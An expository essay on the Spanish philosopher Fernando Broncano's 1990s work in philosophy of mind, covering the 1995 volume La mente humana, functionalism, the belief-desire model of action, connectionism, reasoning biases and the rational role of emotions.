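# Fernando Broncano's early philosophy of mind and the question of artificial minds

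## Broncano's writings of the 1990s and the volume "La mente humana"

Fernando Broncano Rodríguez (born 1954) is a Spanish philosopher who writes on rationality, knowledge, action and technology. In the 1990s he also worked in the philosophy of mind, the study of what thoughts, pains and desires are and how they relate to the body. He received his doctorate from the Universidad de Salamanca in 1981, and the university lists him as a researcher there from 1984 to 2002. By 2001 his papers gave his affiliation as the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, where he became full professor in 2004.

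Broncano came to the philosophy of mind through his work on rationality. He writes in his *Curriculum Vitae* that until 1990 he studied scientific rationality, especially research programmes, the long-running lines of work within which scientists develop their theories. He then turned to how individuals reason, drawing his evidence from experimental psychology. A short biography from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, *Fernando Broncano*, also starts from rationality and treats his work on mind and technology as growing out of it. His long 1992 paper on action supports this account, as it examines what makes conduct rational and hardly discusses consciousness.

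### The texts in order of date

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, carries abstracts of several of the texts that bear on the mind.

- 1985, "La observación y el realismo" ("Observation and realism"). What is it to observe something? Broncano treats observation as gathering information from the environment, with more or less success depending on the theories behind it.
- 1992, "La acción, su razón y su circunstancia" ("Action, its reason and its circumstance"), in the Balearic philosophy journal *Taula* (1992). Are an agent's beliefs and desires enough to explain what people do, above all what they do together?
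- 1992, "Verdad y explicación" ("Truth and explanation"). Can the concept of truth explain anything, and what would it have to represent in order to do so?
- 1995, a review of *How Free Are You?*, Ted Honderich's book on determinism. What becomes of freedom if everything has a cause?
- 1995, *La mente humana* ("The human mind"), as editor. What are minds, and which theories of them deserve a hearing?
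- 1996, *Prototype-based judgements and skepticism about rationality in naturalized epistemology*, a chapter in a collection of Spanish philosophy of science. If people judge by comparing cases with typical examples, does that give grounds to doubt that they are rational?
- 2001, *La educación sentimental* ("Sentimental education"). How can a rational assessment take account of emotion?
- 2006, "Sujeto y subjetividad en la mente extensa" ("Subject and subjectivity in the extended mind"). Can a device outside the skull be part of a mental process?

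The papers of 2001 and 2006 fall outside the decade and are evidence only of what Broncano thought when he wrote them.

"La acción, su razón y su circunstancia" originated at a meeting in Maó, Menorca, in September 1990. For four days, philosophers and psychologists discussed the computational model of the mind with its best-known defender, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. The philosopher Antoni Gomila, who introduced the published papers in *Taula*, lists Broncano among the speakers who attacked one of Fodor's central notions. Josep Corbí, a philosopher from Valencia, also gave a critical paper. Gomila and Corbí later wrote for *La mente humana*, so some of its contributors had been debating the same questions for five years.

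### The 1995 volume

The Madrid publisher Trotta and the Consejo Superior de Investigaciones Científicas, Spain's national research council, jointly published *La mente humana* in 1995. (Broncano's CV gives the year as 1996, but the library catalogues agree on 1995.) The book has 410 pages, with bibliographies and indexes. It is volume 8 of the *Enciclopedia Iberoamericana de Filosofía*, a series that covers one field of philosophy per volume. In Trotta's plan of the series, it comes between a volume on logic and one on epistemic rationality, the rationality of belief.

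The first two chapters are on rival theories of mind. Eduardo Rabossi wrote on the identity of mind and body (pages 17 to 42), and Manuel García-Carpintero wrote "El funcionalismo" (pages 43 to 76). Carlos Beorlegui relied on both for a survey lecture in San Salvador in 2004, and his citations show some of what they cover. In *Filosofía de la mente*, Beorlegui cites Rabossi on the identity theory and, from page 31 of the volume, on eliminativism, the more drastic proposal to stop talking about mental states and describe only the brain. From García-Carpintero he takes a distinction between functionalism that starts from computation, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, and functionalism that starts from the analysis of ordinary mental concepts, which goes back to David Lewis.

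Gomila's chapter, "Evolución y lenguaje" (pages 273 to 300), extends the book's scope from the relation between mind and brain to how an animal capable of language evolved. Rivera Arrizabalaga and Rivera Velasco list it among the sources for *Origen del lenguaje*, a study that combines linguistics with archaeology and neurology. The topic suited Broncano, the book's editor, who had written in Taula that any theory of action must now take into account that human beings are products of natural evolution and depend on their environment.

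Corbí and Josep Lluís Prades contributed a chapter on connectionism, the modelling of thought as activity in networks of simple units, and Broncano wrote one on the rational control of conduct. The chapters by Rabossi, García-Carpintero and Gomila together fill 88 pages, about a fifth of the book, so this list of chapters is certainly incomplete. The sixteen pages before Rabossi's chapter could contain an editor's introduction, but no work that cites these chapters quotes one.

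Broncano describes the volume in his CV as a reference point for newcomers to the subject in Spain and Ibero-America. As its editor he is not an independent judge, but university reading lists give his claim some support. The *Bibliografía básica* at the Universidad de Málaga includes the chapter on connectionism, and the *Bibliografía complementaria* at UNAM, the national university of Mexico, includes García-Carpintero's chapter.

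Broncano edited "La mente humana", but editing a chapter does not mean he endorsed it. What Rabossi wrote about the brain is evidence of Rabossi's views and of the debate that Broncano thought worth bringing together. Many philosophers treat the identity theory and functionalism as competitors, and the order of the chapters does not show which one Broncano preferred. Evidence of his own opinions has to come from what he signed as author.

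### Identity theory and multiple realisability

The identity theory holds that mental states are brain states. U. T. Place, J. J. C. Smart and Herbert Feigl developed it, and according to Beorlegui it was the most widely accepted theory of mind in the 1960s. Its stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. This means that pain and the firing are the same thing, just as water is H2O, and not that the firing merely causes or accompanies pain.

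A comparable claim is that a brake is a steel disc gripped by a pair of pads. This is an adequate description of the brakes in most modern cars, but it doesn't explain what a brake is, because some bicycle brakes press rubber blocks against the wheel rim instead.

Two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. So when some critics object that "pain" presents its object from the inside and "C-fibre firing" presents it through neurophysiology, this does not by itself show that the terms refer to different things. The bicycle example illustrates a more serious objection, which philosophers call multiple realisability, that physically different things can carry out the same function. A brake may be a disc with pads, a drum with shoes inside it, a wooden block against a cart wheel, or an electromagnet that drags on a turning metal plate. These have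 no material or mechanism in common, but each is a brake because it slows a wheel when somebody works the control.

Functionalism likewise holds that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, not what it is made of. In his encyclopedia article *El funcionalismo* (1996), the American philosopher Ned Block draws the consequence for the identity theory: if a creature without a brain can think, then thinking cannot be a brain state.

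Wooden brakes can be seen on carts, but whether a being without a brain would have thoughts or pains is the point in dispute, and an identity theorist can deny that it would. The brake example therefore makes multiple realisability easy to understand without proving that it holds of minds.

Functionalists disagree about how much of the identity theory they must give up. Lewis took the word "pain" to work like "the winning number", which picks out different numbers in different lotteries. "Pain" would then name a brain state in human beings and perhaps a circuit state in a robot, and an identity theory could still be true of human beings. Most other functionalists keep less of the theory. They accept that each particular pain is some physical event, and deny only that all pains share a single physical property.

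### How a role defines a state

Take a parking brake that works by a push button. It has two states, released and engaged. Press the button while the brake is released, and it engages and a lamp on the dashboard lights up. Press again, and the brake releases and the lamp goes out. The released state then has an exact definition:

x is in the released state = there are properties P and Q such that (1) if x has P and someone presses the button, x comes to have Q and the lamp lights; (2) if x has Q and someone presses the button, x comes to have P and the lamp goes out; and (3) x has P.

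The example adapts one of Block's, a small machine that indicates whether it has received an odd or an even number of signals. The definition mentions a button, a lamp and two properties, and it identifies the properties only by how they lead to each other and to the lamp. It does not mention cables or hydraulic fluid, so a slack cable can play the role of P in one car and low fluid pressure can play it in another.

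Block defines pain on the same pattern, with a theory that he admits is silly:

x is in pain = there are properties P and Q such that sitting on a tack causes P, P causes both Q and a cry of "ouch", and x has P.

Here Q stands for worry. A serious theory would contain many mental terms and would replace all of them with variables at once. Call the theory T, suppose that it has n mental terms and that "pain" is the seventeenth, and write i₁, i₂ and so on for sensory inputs and o₁, o₂ and so on for behaviour. Then:

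x is in pain = ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁, …, Fₙ, i₁, …, o₁, …) and x has F₁₇].

The symbol ∃ means "there is a property". No mental word remains on the right-hand side. Behaviourists, who had earlier held that a mental state is a disposition to behave in a certain way, wanted to define mental states without mental words too. But they had trouble with someone who hides a toothache, because what people do when they are in pain depends on what else they believe and want. A functionalist can include those beliefs and desires in T and define them together with pain.

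Physical properties realise a functional property when they are sufficient for it to be present. The slack cable, for example, realises the released state. Block also requires that a realisation would have behaved correctly had the input been different, which rules out coincidental matches with the definition. If a car rolls into deep mud just as the driver presses the pedal, it slows as it would with a brake, but the mud does not count as a realisation because it would have slowed the car even if the driver had not pressed the pedal.

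Functionalism leaves open what minds are made of. Block points out that even an immaterial soul could satisfy a functionalist definition of a mind, provided it moved from state to state as the definition requires. The theory therefore does not imply materialism, although most functionalists have been materialists of some kind.

### Representation, content and folk psychology

The dashboard lamp, unlike the pads, stands for the fact that the brake is on, and it can be wrong, for instance when a damaged wire keeps it lit after the brake has released. A mental representation is an inner state that likewise stands for something, correctly or incorrectly. Its content is what it is about, which in the lamp's case is that the brake is on. Philosophers distinguish the content from the vehicle, the physical state or process that carries it, which here is a glowing bulb. A buzzer could carry the same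 content. The comparison has a limit, since the lamp has its meaning only because engineers and drivers use it that way.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of predicting and explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. For example, someone might say that a driver braked because she believed a child was about to step into the road and she wanted to avoid hitting the child. People can give and understand this explanation without knowing anything about nerve fibres. But it depends on the content of the driver's belief, since the same desire would not have led her to brake if she had believed the road was clear.

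Block distinguishes two kinds of functionalism by whether the theory T in the definition of pain is folk psychology or whatever scientific psychology eventually finds. If T is folk psychology, the definitions aim to capture what people ordinarily mean by "pain" or "belief". If T is scientific psychology, they need only pick out the right states, and they may draw on findings that no ordinary speaker has heard of.

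Broncano himself used functional description. In Taula he wrote that we describe human actions, like other biological facts, in a way that abstracts from the system that performs them. His example is digestion, the breaking down of food into units the body can absorb, which organs unlike ours could in principle also do. He makes the same point about tools, which people can build from many materials. But he adds an element missing from Block's definitions. We are interested in the *normal* function of a tool or an organ, and nobody can identify that function without asking what the part contributes to the whole. A brake with worn-out pads no longer slows the car, so a definition based on actual effects would exclude it, but it is still a brake, though a bad one. Broncano says he loosely follows the American philosopher Ruth Millikan here.

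He also says in the same paper that mental states are nothing but brain states that contain information and can act on the organs of action. This is compatible with both identity theory and the functionalist view that the brain realises the functions in human beings, but Broncano's remarks on digestion and tools make the functionalist reading more natural.

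## How beliefs and desires can explain and cause actions

In *La acción, su razón y su circunstancia* (*Taula* 15, pp. 49–67), Broncano (1992) argues that people's beliefs and desires are necessary but not sufficient to explain what they do. He says little there about how a belief can move a body at all. Josep Corbí and Josep Lluís Prades made that their subject in the 1995 volume.

### The belief-desire-action model

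Intentional explanation follows a scheme that Broncano traces from Aristotle to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. It has four parts:

- an aim, O;
- a desire to achieve O;
- a belief, true or false, that achieving O requires doing A;
- the action A, which the desire and the belief cause.

Suppose a woman at a bus stop raises her arm because she wants the approaching bus to stop and believes it will do so only if she signals. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief. Someone waiting for a different bus would keep her arm down, and so would a visitor who thought that buses halt at every stop. The belief explains her action even if it is false because the driver was going to stop anyway. Philosophers who use this scheme treat complex actions, such as travelling to work, as combinations of simple ones.

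Broncano accepts the model as the best account of what is special about intelligent beings, which he takes to be their ability to give things meaning. But he thinks it presupposes a common-sense image of human beings that conflicts with the scientific image produced by the social, cognitive and biological sciences. He gives few details of the conflict and refers the reader to Stephen Stich and Daniel Dennett, two American philosophers who had questioned how literally scientists can take talk of beliefs. His own question is whether the model can place us properly in nature.

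Broncano does not think that science can simply replace intentional explanation, and he explains why with an example from Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Some caterpillars climb upwards when they leave the cocoon. If light falls unevenly on their eyes, the legs on the darker side move faster, which usually takes them up the tree, unless someone puts a strong lamp at the foot of the trunk. An observer might say that the caterpillars are looking for the tenderest leaves, but once we know the mechanism, we can drop that description and lose nothing. Broncano holds that we cannot do the same with intelligent conduct, because an action is intentional only if a representation caused it.

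### Why Broncano thinks the model is not enough

Broncano's argument for his conclusion runs roughly as follows.

1. To explain an action is to fit it to a pattern of normal conduct. Nobody knows of laws that govern intentional conduct. When we explain the raised arm, we mean that a rational agent in similar circumstances would have done something similar.
2. What is normal depends on the environment and on the agent's culture. Raising an arm is a normal way to stop a bus only where drivers and passengers share that convention.
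3. Circumstances help to settle which action somebody has performed. Broncano borrows a case from the philosopher John Perry. You and I each sit forty centimetres from a glass of water and lift it to our lips. Our movements are alike, but the results differ, since in one case you drink and in the other I do.
4. Success depends on circumstances too. Perry calls an action efficient if it can achieve its aim in different circumstances, and an environment benevolent if it helps the action succeed. The woman may have a true belief and raise her arm correctly, and the bus will still pass her if fog hides her from the driver.
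5. The actions that Broncano regards as models of practical rationality are cooperative. In these, each agent has to guess what the others intend and make their own intentions clear.

He concludes that what is in the agent's head is not enough to determine or explain the action.

The glass of water example shows that we classify actions partly by their circumstances, but not that the circumstances help to cause the movement. The same nerve signals might lift the glass in both cases, and Fodor could reply that psychology has to explain only the lifting. He could support that reply with his notion of narrow content, the part of a thought's content that depends solely on what is inside the head. Broncano attacked this notion at the Maó meeting. He answers the reply itself in a footnote, where he writes that causation is no less sensitive to context than actions are. He does not argue for this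 at length, although his disagreement with Fodor largely depends on it.

Broncano uses a computer program to illustrate the point about cooperation. BKG, which Hans Berliner designed to play backgammon, beat the reigning world champion in Monte Carlo. Each position had about four hundred possible continuations. BKG assigned values to the most interesting ones, followed them to a certain depth and chose the best. Broncano grants that BKG interacted with the situation on the board, but says it did not interact with its opponent, because it made no conjectures about what the opponent would do. He therefore calls it rational only "vicariously". He adds that he takes no position for or against artificial intelligence, and that a poker program by Nicholas Findler came much closer to real interaction. His main objection is to what BKG computed, not what it was made of, so it would not apply to a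 program that modelled its opponent.

He is also wary of treating rational action as the execution of a plan. He describes a planning program by Robert Wilensky that detects goals, proposes plans, tries them out in imagined situations, weighs competing goals and then acts. He contrasts this with Lucy Suchman's study of people using a photocopier with a tutorial program. The users misunderstood its instructions because the designers had followed an ideal model of rational conduct and ignored the particular situation. Suchman compares European navigators, who correct their course against a chart, with the islanders of Truk in the Pacific, who can always point to their destination but have no plan of the voyage. The islanders steer by currents, seaweed, the colour of the water and the flight of birds. Broncano thinks that people can make plans only because they can already act sensibly without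 one, and he does not conclude that there are two kinds of rationality.

### The soprano and the glass

Throughout the paper, Broncano assumes that a mental state can cause a movement because of its content. He calls Dretske's defence of the causal power of cognitive states very convincing and does not argue the point further.

Corbí and Prades, in *El conexionismo y su impacto en la filosofía de la mente*, treat it as unsolved. Their chapter occupies pages 151 to 174 of *La mente humana*, between Jesús Ezquerro's on the architecture of the mind and Juan José Acero's on theories of mental content. They start from two convictions that are both hard to give up:

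- **The mentalist intuition:** beliefs, desires and similar states have content, and they guide a person's conduct in virtue of that content.
- **The physicalist conviction:** the world is physically closed, so every event in it has a physical explanation.

Dretske illustrates the tension with a soprano who wants to break a glass with her voice. The glass shatters just as she sings "do not destroy my fragile heart". The words have a meaning, but it was the pitch that broke the glass, and it would have done so even if she had sung nonsense syllables. The content of our beliefs may be just as irrelevant to the movements of our bodies. The woman's arm goes up because nerve signals reach her muscles, and those signals have physical causes of their own, so it is not obvious what her belief about the bus contributes.

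Corbí and Prades put the problem in two lines, where M is a mental state, F a physical property and C a piece of conduct:

M → C

F → C

The physicalist conviction requires a generalisation of the form F → C for every one of the form M → C. F then seems to do all the causing, and M seems to be epiphenomenal, a by-product with no effects. But there is good reason to doubt this argument, because it would also deny causal power to the properties studied by chemistry, biology and geology, which are not those of basic physics either.

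Functionalists reply that physical properties realise mental ones, as they realise the property of being a brake. Two physically identical objects therefore cannot differ in their functional properties. On this basis Corbí and Prades formulate a test, which they call cognitive physicalism. A property is causally relevant if and only if

1. a physical theory postulates it, or
2. it belongs to a functional theory and we can specify the physical properties that realise it.

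If beliefs meet condition 2, their content can make a difference without any break in the chain of physical causes.

This reply has since been challenged. Prades (2006), in *Filosofía de la Mente: el estado de la cuestión*, reports an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If an arm movement has a complete physical cause, and the belief is not a second cause, then the belief must be that physical cause. Kim infers that mental properties are physical properties, which would turn functionalism back into a form of identity theory. Prades writes that functionalists lost their innocence on this point in the last years of the twentieth century.

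### Fodor's language of thought

To pass the test, a theory of mind must show how differences in content correspond to physical differences. Fodor proposed that thoughts are formulas in an inner language, the language of thought. Like the formulas of logic, they have a syntax, which is the form of the symbols and the way they combine. Syntax can have effects, just as a key's shape determines which locks it opens.

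Take the inference from "if this is my bus, I should signal" and "this is my bus" to "I should signal". A machine can carry it out without understanding anything about buses. It needs only a rule that whenever it finds a formula of the form "if P, then Q" together with P, it writes down Q. The rule mentions only shapes, yet it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Fodor credits Alan Turing and the symbolic models that followed with showing in this way how meaning can act through form. The full proposal has two links:

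brain states *realise* formulas; formulas *encode* contents.

The soprano could have sung other words at the same pitch. If Fodor is right, thinking is different, because in the language of thought every difference in content goes with a difference in syntax. Corbí and Prades call syntax Fodor's new pineal gland, after the organ where Descartes thought soul and body met.

Symbolic models also explain why thought is productive, meaning that people can form an indefinite number of thoughts from a limited stock of elements. But as Corbí and Prades present it, Fodor's main argument for these models was that nobody knew another way to reconcile the mentalist intuition with physicalism. That argument would weaken if someone found an alternative.

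### Three difficulties

Corbí and Prades report that content seems to depend on a creature's surroundings. Two physically identical people who grew up in different towns might each think "the mayor is lying" but be thinking of different mayors. If such cases are possible, no set of brain properties is sufficient to give a thought its content, and the chain from brain to syntax to content fails at the step from syntax to content.

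Thoughts can also be wrong. In the fog, the woman might mistake a lorry for her bus. A physical description of her brain at that moment could be complete without mentioning that she is mistaken. Corbí and Prades say that physics has no place for norms, so it is hard to see what physical fact could make a thought incorrect.

The remaining difficulty is speed. Someone who walks into the kitchen to make breakfast need not work out that the colour of the wall tiles has no effect on the taste of the coffee. Symbolic models have trouble selecting what is relevant in this way, which Corbí and Prades call the frame problem. A programmer can list what matters in each type of situation, but the computer then copes badly with the unexpected. The computer could instead go through everything it knows before each action, but this would take far too long at the speed of signals in the brain. *Evaluating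 Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes originally used the name for the narrower problem of how a system can deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged.

The frame problem counts against symbolic models as a description of how people think, but it leaves open whether a fast enough symbolic machine could think in its own way. The difficulties about surroundings and error are more fundamental, because they concern how any physical state could have content.

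### What connectionist models offered in 1995

Connectionist models are as old as symbolic ones. Both go back to the 1940s, but connectionist research collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised it in *Perceptrons* (1969), and revived only in the 1980s. The connections in a network let its units either excite or inhibit one another. In a simple form, the activation of a unit is

a = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b),

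where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations of the units connected to it, w₁, w₂ and so on are the strengths of the connections, and b is a bias belonging to the unit itself.

Corbí and Prades imagine three units that stand for "feather", "fur" and "flies". If the connection from "feather" to "flies" has a strength of 0.8 and the one from "fur" has a strength of −0.6, then, with no bias, an animal with feathers gives "flies" an input of 0.8. An animal with both feathers and fur gives it 0.2, so the network weakly favours "flies", where a symbolic program might halt unless somebody had foreseen the conflict. The network learns by changing the strengths. If "feather" and "flies" are often active together, the connection between them grows stronger.

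This seemed to help with the frame problem. Activation spreads through the whole network in a few steps, so everything the network has learned can influence the result without searching through separate items. Connectionists could also offer their own account of how content has effects, using patterns of activity instead of formulas. This threatened Fodor's claim that there was no alternative.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had already replied in 1988. Thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They explained this by saying that thoughts have parts that can recur in other thoughts. They argued that connectionist states have no such parts, and that a network could therefore at most be the machinery that runs a symbolic system.

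Paul Smolensky answered with a method for analysing the state of a network mathematically. The state for "cup with coffee" would be a list of the activations of units such as "hot liquid" and "curved porcelain surface", and one could calculate the state's parts from that list. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that these parts have no separate physical existence in the network and therefore cannot cause anything. Corbí and Prades side with Tim van Gelder, who replied that a whole can determine its parts without visibly containing them. His example was Kurt Gödel's numbering of logical formulas. If p is given the number 3, the arrow 1 and q 2, the formula p → q becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. Factorising 600 recovers p and q, although neither is visible in the figure itself.

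Corbí and Prades conclude that connectionism is a real alternative to the language of thought, though they consider the question open and allow that the mind might combine the two. They were writing about the networks of their day, and neural networks now produce human-like language. But Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that a model whose makers had said it matched human systematicity struggled with rules even slightly unlike those in its training data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives a more favourable picture, in which networks are becoming more compositional and people often depart from strict rules too.

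The chapter ends with the reservation that network models do no better than symbolic ones at explaining how content can depend on surroundings or how a thought can be wrong. Corbí and Prades suspect that the problem is cognitive physicalism, which may be stronger than our physicalist intuitions require.

Corbí had given a reason for this suspicion in Taula in 1992. West Germany's winning goal in the 1990 World Cup final filled the streets with people and raised the players' bonuses, so it had effects. But it is very hard to list physical conditions sufficient for something to be such a goal. The ball must cross the line in a match, not in training, under the current rules and in a competition organised by various institutions. The list soon includes events far from the stadium. Corbí therefore proposed a weaker set of conditions, under which a property is a cause if it figures in a causal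 law, it depends on the physical properties of the world as a whole, and no more general and rigorous theory explains the same events without it.

These conditions lead to a sensible result in the soprano example, because acoustics explains the broken glass without mentioning her words. Beliefs meet the conditions for now, since, as Corbí says, nobody is close to a better theory of what intentional psychology explains. But whether beliefs count as causes then depends on what science later discovers.

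### Where the two texts meet

The caterpillars and the soprano come from the same book by Dretske, but Broncano uses Dretske differently from Corbí and Prades. Broncano thought Dretske had largely dealt with the question of whether mental states are causes, so he asked what else an explanation of action needs. Corbí and Prades took from Dretske the example that makes that question difficult.

Broncano, like Corbí and Prades, holds that meaning depends on more than what is in the head. He uses this view as a premise about action, while Corbí and Prades use it as an objection to Fodor. Broncano also describes mental states as a network, so attributing a belief to somebody means placing it among many others. Corbí and Prades argue that connectionist models can accommodate this but the language of thought cannot, because each formula would have to keep a fixed content whatever else the person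 believed.

Broncano may not have shared Corbí and Prades's preference for connectionism. In 1992 he expected connectionist models to be very useful for understanding skills, such as those his plumber had and he lacked, but he did not say that they explained how content causes action. He also did not express their doubts about physicalism. Broncano treats norms as part of explanation itself, because giving someone's reasons means reconstructing a causal process by the standards of rational conduct. Corbí and Prades instead ask how a physical process could be subject to such standards, and they leave that question unanswered.

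## Rationality, reasoning errors and emotions

In 1992, Broncano wrote that giving someone's reasons means applying the standards of rational conduct. By then, psychologists had spent more than two decades collecting evidence that people often fall short of those standards. Many people make the same mistakes on the same problems, so the failures are not random. Erana and Stainton (2025), in *La psicología de la justificación*, describe how this evidence raised doubts about whether people meet, or even could meet, the criteria of good reasoning that philosophers traditionally propose. Broncano discussed the matter in his chapter of *La mente humana*.

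### Biases and the four cards

The chapter, "El control racional de la conducta" ("The rational control of conduct"), occupies pages 301 to 331. This account of its contents relies on *Un nuevo sesgo en la racionalidad* (2009) by the Argentine philosopher Laura García, who quotes from the chapter and credits it with a classification of errors. On page 314 Broncano writes that biases, meaning systematic errors in reasoning, give a much more relevant view of the mind's most basic structures than valid reasoning does. García presents this as a belief of some experimental psychologists, so Broncano may be reporting their view rather than stating his own.

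The idea is plausible. A child who works out that 41 − 17 = 24 could have used any of several methods, but one who answers 36, and makes similar mistakes in other sums, is probably taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

One of the problems in the chapter is the selection task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966 and studied further with Philip Johnson-Laird. Participants see four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and participants must turn over as few cards as possible to find out whether the rule is true.

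| Card | What the hidden side might show | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A | an odd number | yes |
| D | any number | no, the rule does not mention consonants |
| 4 | a vowel or a consonant | no, the rule allows both |
| 7 | a vowel | yes |

The answer is therefore A and 7. García reports that between 60 and 80 per cent of people choose A and 4, and that they stick to their choice even after someone explains the solution. Yet the same people know the inference they need, *modus tollens*, which concludes "not P" from "if P, then Q" and "not Q". They use it whenever they see a dry street and conclude that it has not rained.

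One could object that puzzles about letters and numbers reveal little about how people normally think. García notes that people do better when the material comes from everyday life. A barman who must ensure that everyone drinking beer is over eighteen will check the beer drinkers and the under-eighteens, which is equivalent to turning over A and 7. The philosopher E. J. Lowe, whom she quotes, concludes that people show their rationality mainly in ordinary circumstances, not in the laboratory. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the cards that people cannot reason, but it doesn't affect the point about the mind's structure. If people solve one version of a problem and fail another with the same logical form, they are probably not relying on logical form alone.

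García also credits Broncano with distinguishing three kinds of error about probability:

- People ignore the base rate, which is how common something is before one looks at the particular case.
- They ignore the size of the sample, as when a tourist meets two rude waiters and decides that all the waiters in the city are rude.
- They give too much weight to whatever stands out, for example by judging someone's whole personality from its most noticeable traits.

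### Judging by resemblance

Broncano's 1996 chapter is about judgements that rely on prototypes. A prototype is a typical example of a category, or a set of typical features, that people compare new cases with. For most people, a robin is closer to the prototype of a bird than a penguin is. Following the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, García describes prototypes as models that people use unconsciously and that make their reasoning more efficient.

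Comparison with a prototype goes wrong when it takes the place of the base rate. Suppose that a room contains 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that someone describes one of them, picked at random, as a careful man who likes mathematical puzzles. Suppose also that the description fits 60 per cent of the engineers and 30 per cent of the lawyers. It then fits 18 engineers and 21 lawyers, so the probability that the man is an engineer is

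18 / (18 + 21) ≈ 0.46.

He resembles the typical engineer but is slightly more likely to be a lawyer. If the room had contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the probability that he was an engineer would have been 42 / (42 + 9), or about 0.82. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set a problem of this type in 1973, and their participants gave nearly the same answers whichever mixture they had been told about.

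García describes another of their experiments, in which people judged a deadly earthquake to be more probable in California than in North America. The participants seem to have relied on the strong association between California and earthquakes. García treats the case as neglect of the base rate, but the mistake is more basic, because California is part of North America and an earthquake there cannot be more probable than one in North America as a whole.

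### Do the errors justify scepticism?

Broncano (1996), in *Prototype-based judgements and skepticism about rationality in naturalized epistemology*, approaches the question through the history of scepticism. Some ancient sceptics suspended judgement about everything beyond appearances to reach peace of mind. Descartes and his successors accepted much of the sceptics' argument and held that only "the given", what appears directly to the mind, could justify a belief. But they still trusted reason to tell knowledge from opinion, even if it could not prove that an external world existed.

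Doubts based on reasoning errors go further because they concern reason itself. The abstract of the 1996 chapter does not mention prototypes or include Broncano's verdict on these doubts, so his answer has to come from later papers.

In 2001 Broncano wrote that people reason with so little time and information that they would constantly break the laws of logic without default inferences, in which one draws the normal conclusion without checking all the facts. In the standard example, one knows that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and concludes that Tweety flies. Anyone who then learns that Tweety is a penguin withdraws the conclusion, whereas in deductive logic a valid inference stays valid whatever premises one adds. Broncano lists both prototypes and default conclusions as ways of getting new information from what one already knows. He suggests that rationality may be the ability to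 choose the inferences that suit each context, without rigid rules.

A year later, in *Normatividad epistémica y capacidad metarrepresentacional* (2002), Broncano added an evolutionary argument. He says that a general mechanism of perfect inference would have been uneconomical, and that a species equipped with one would have perished from too much information. On this view, shortcuts are part of what makes a limited mind rational. The answer "A and 4" is still wrong, but a mistake in the card task is weak evidence that the method behind it is bad.

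Other critics blamed the experiments. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1991 that many of the errors disappear when the question is about frequencies, such as how many people out of a hundred, rather than the probability of a single case. Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, reviews the long quarrel that followed, which some call the "Rationality Wars".

Stephen Stich raised a harder problem for Broncano by asking what entitles a philosopher to call an inference correct, unless we have already accepted the standard he is using. Broncano thinks this question is damaging for anyone who derives the norms of knowledge from a prior norm of rationality. He looks for the source of these norms in natural capacities instead, and compares knowledge with health. What counts as healthy depends on a person's age and situation, but doctors can still tell who is sick and who is well.

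The comparison answers the worry that a standard relative to circumstances is no standard at all. It may not answer Stich, who could ask why we should accept the standards that evolution happened to leave us with. Broncano also holds in the 2002 paper that our cognitive system evolved to make conditional reasoning possible, yet most people fail the selection task, which is a problem in conditional reasoning. The best evidence for his view is that they succeed when the material is familiar.

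Many philosophers think that naturalised epistemology, which studies knowledge as part of the natural world, can set sceptical challenges aside. Jiménez-Rolland points out in *Naturalizing skepticism* that doing so makes it doubtful whether naturalised epistemology is still epistemology in the philosophical sense. The complaint has less force against Broncano, who says he wants to answer the sceptic by explaining which capacities our judgements about knowledge presuppose.

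### Emotions and long projects

According to García, Broncano already gave emotions a role in 1995. On page 317 of his chapter, he writes that they act as filters that detect interests and dangers, and that the prefrontal areas of the brain help to assess which features of an event matter for a person's aims. His 2001 paper, "La educación sentimental", develops this idea to explain when a rational assessment must consider emotion.

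Broncano thinks it must do so when the project being assessed fills a large part of a life. The usual theory of beliefs and desires is good enough for deciding whether to double-park or drive round the block again. But he agrees with the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos that there is no instant rationality, and he applies the word "rational" to projects, episodes and institutions.

Broncano's main example is Frédéric Moreau, the hero of Flaubert's novel *Sentimental Education*, who spends years in love with a married woman. When she is widowed and offers herself to him, his passion has turned into nostalgia and he cannot act on it. Although Frédéric may not have miscalculated at any particular moment, Broncano counts an emotional failure on this scale as a failure of rationality. He says the same of the Paris revolution of 1848 as Marx described it. He argues that a theory of rationality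 that cannot count such cases as failures undermines itself, because by its standards it would sometimes be more rational not to be rational.

A critic could agree that Frédéric's life went badly but deny that he was irrational. In the novel, Frédéric and his friend Deslauriers blame chance, circumstances and the age they were born into. Broncano offers little reply beyond the claim that a theory of rationality would be a poor one if it did not address such lives, and much of the paper depends on the reader accepting that claim.

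He also sees a difficulty in his own position. If emotions have content, that content is either connected with the content of our reasons or not. If it is not, emotions and reasons may guide us in different directions. If it is, the reasons seem sufficient to guide us, and we could manage without the emotions.

To avoid this dilemma, Broncano borrows Ruth Millikan's notion of a representation that describes and directs at once. He explains the difference with an example from John Searle. A shopper's list is directive, because the shopper must make the trolley match the list. A detective who follows the shopper and writes down each item has a descriptive list, which must match the trolley. A hen's call to her chicks both describes and directs, since it signals that there is food and brings them to it. Millikan regards such signals as more primitive than a statement with an order attached.

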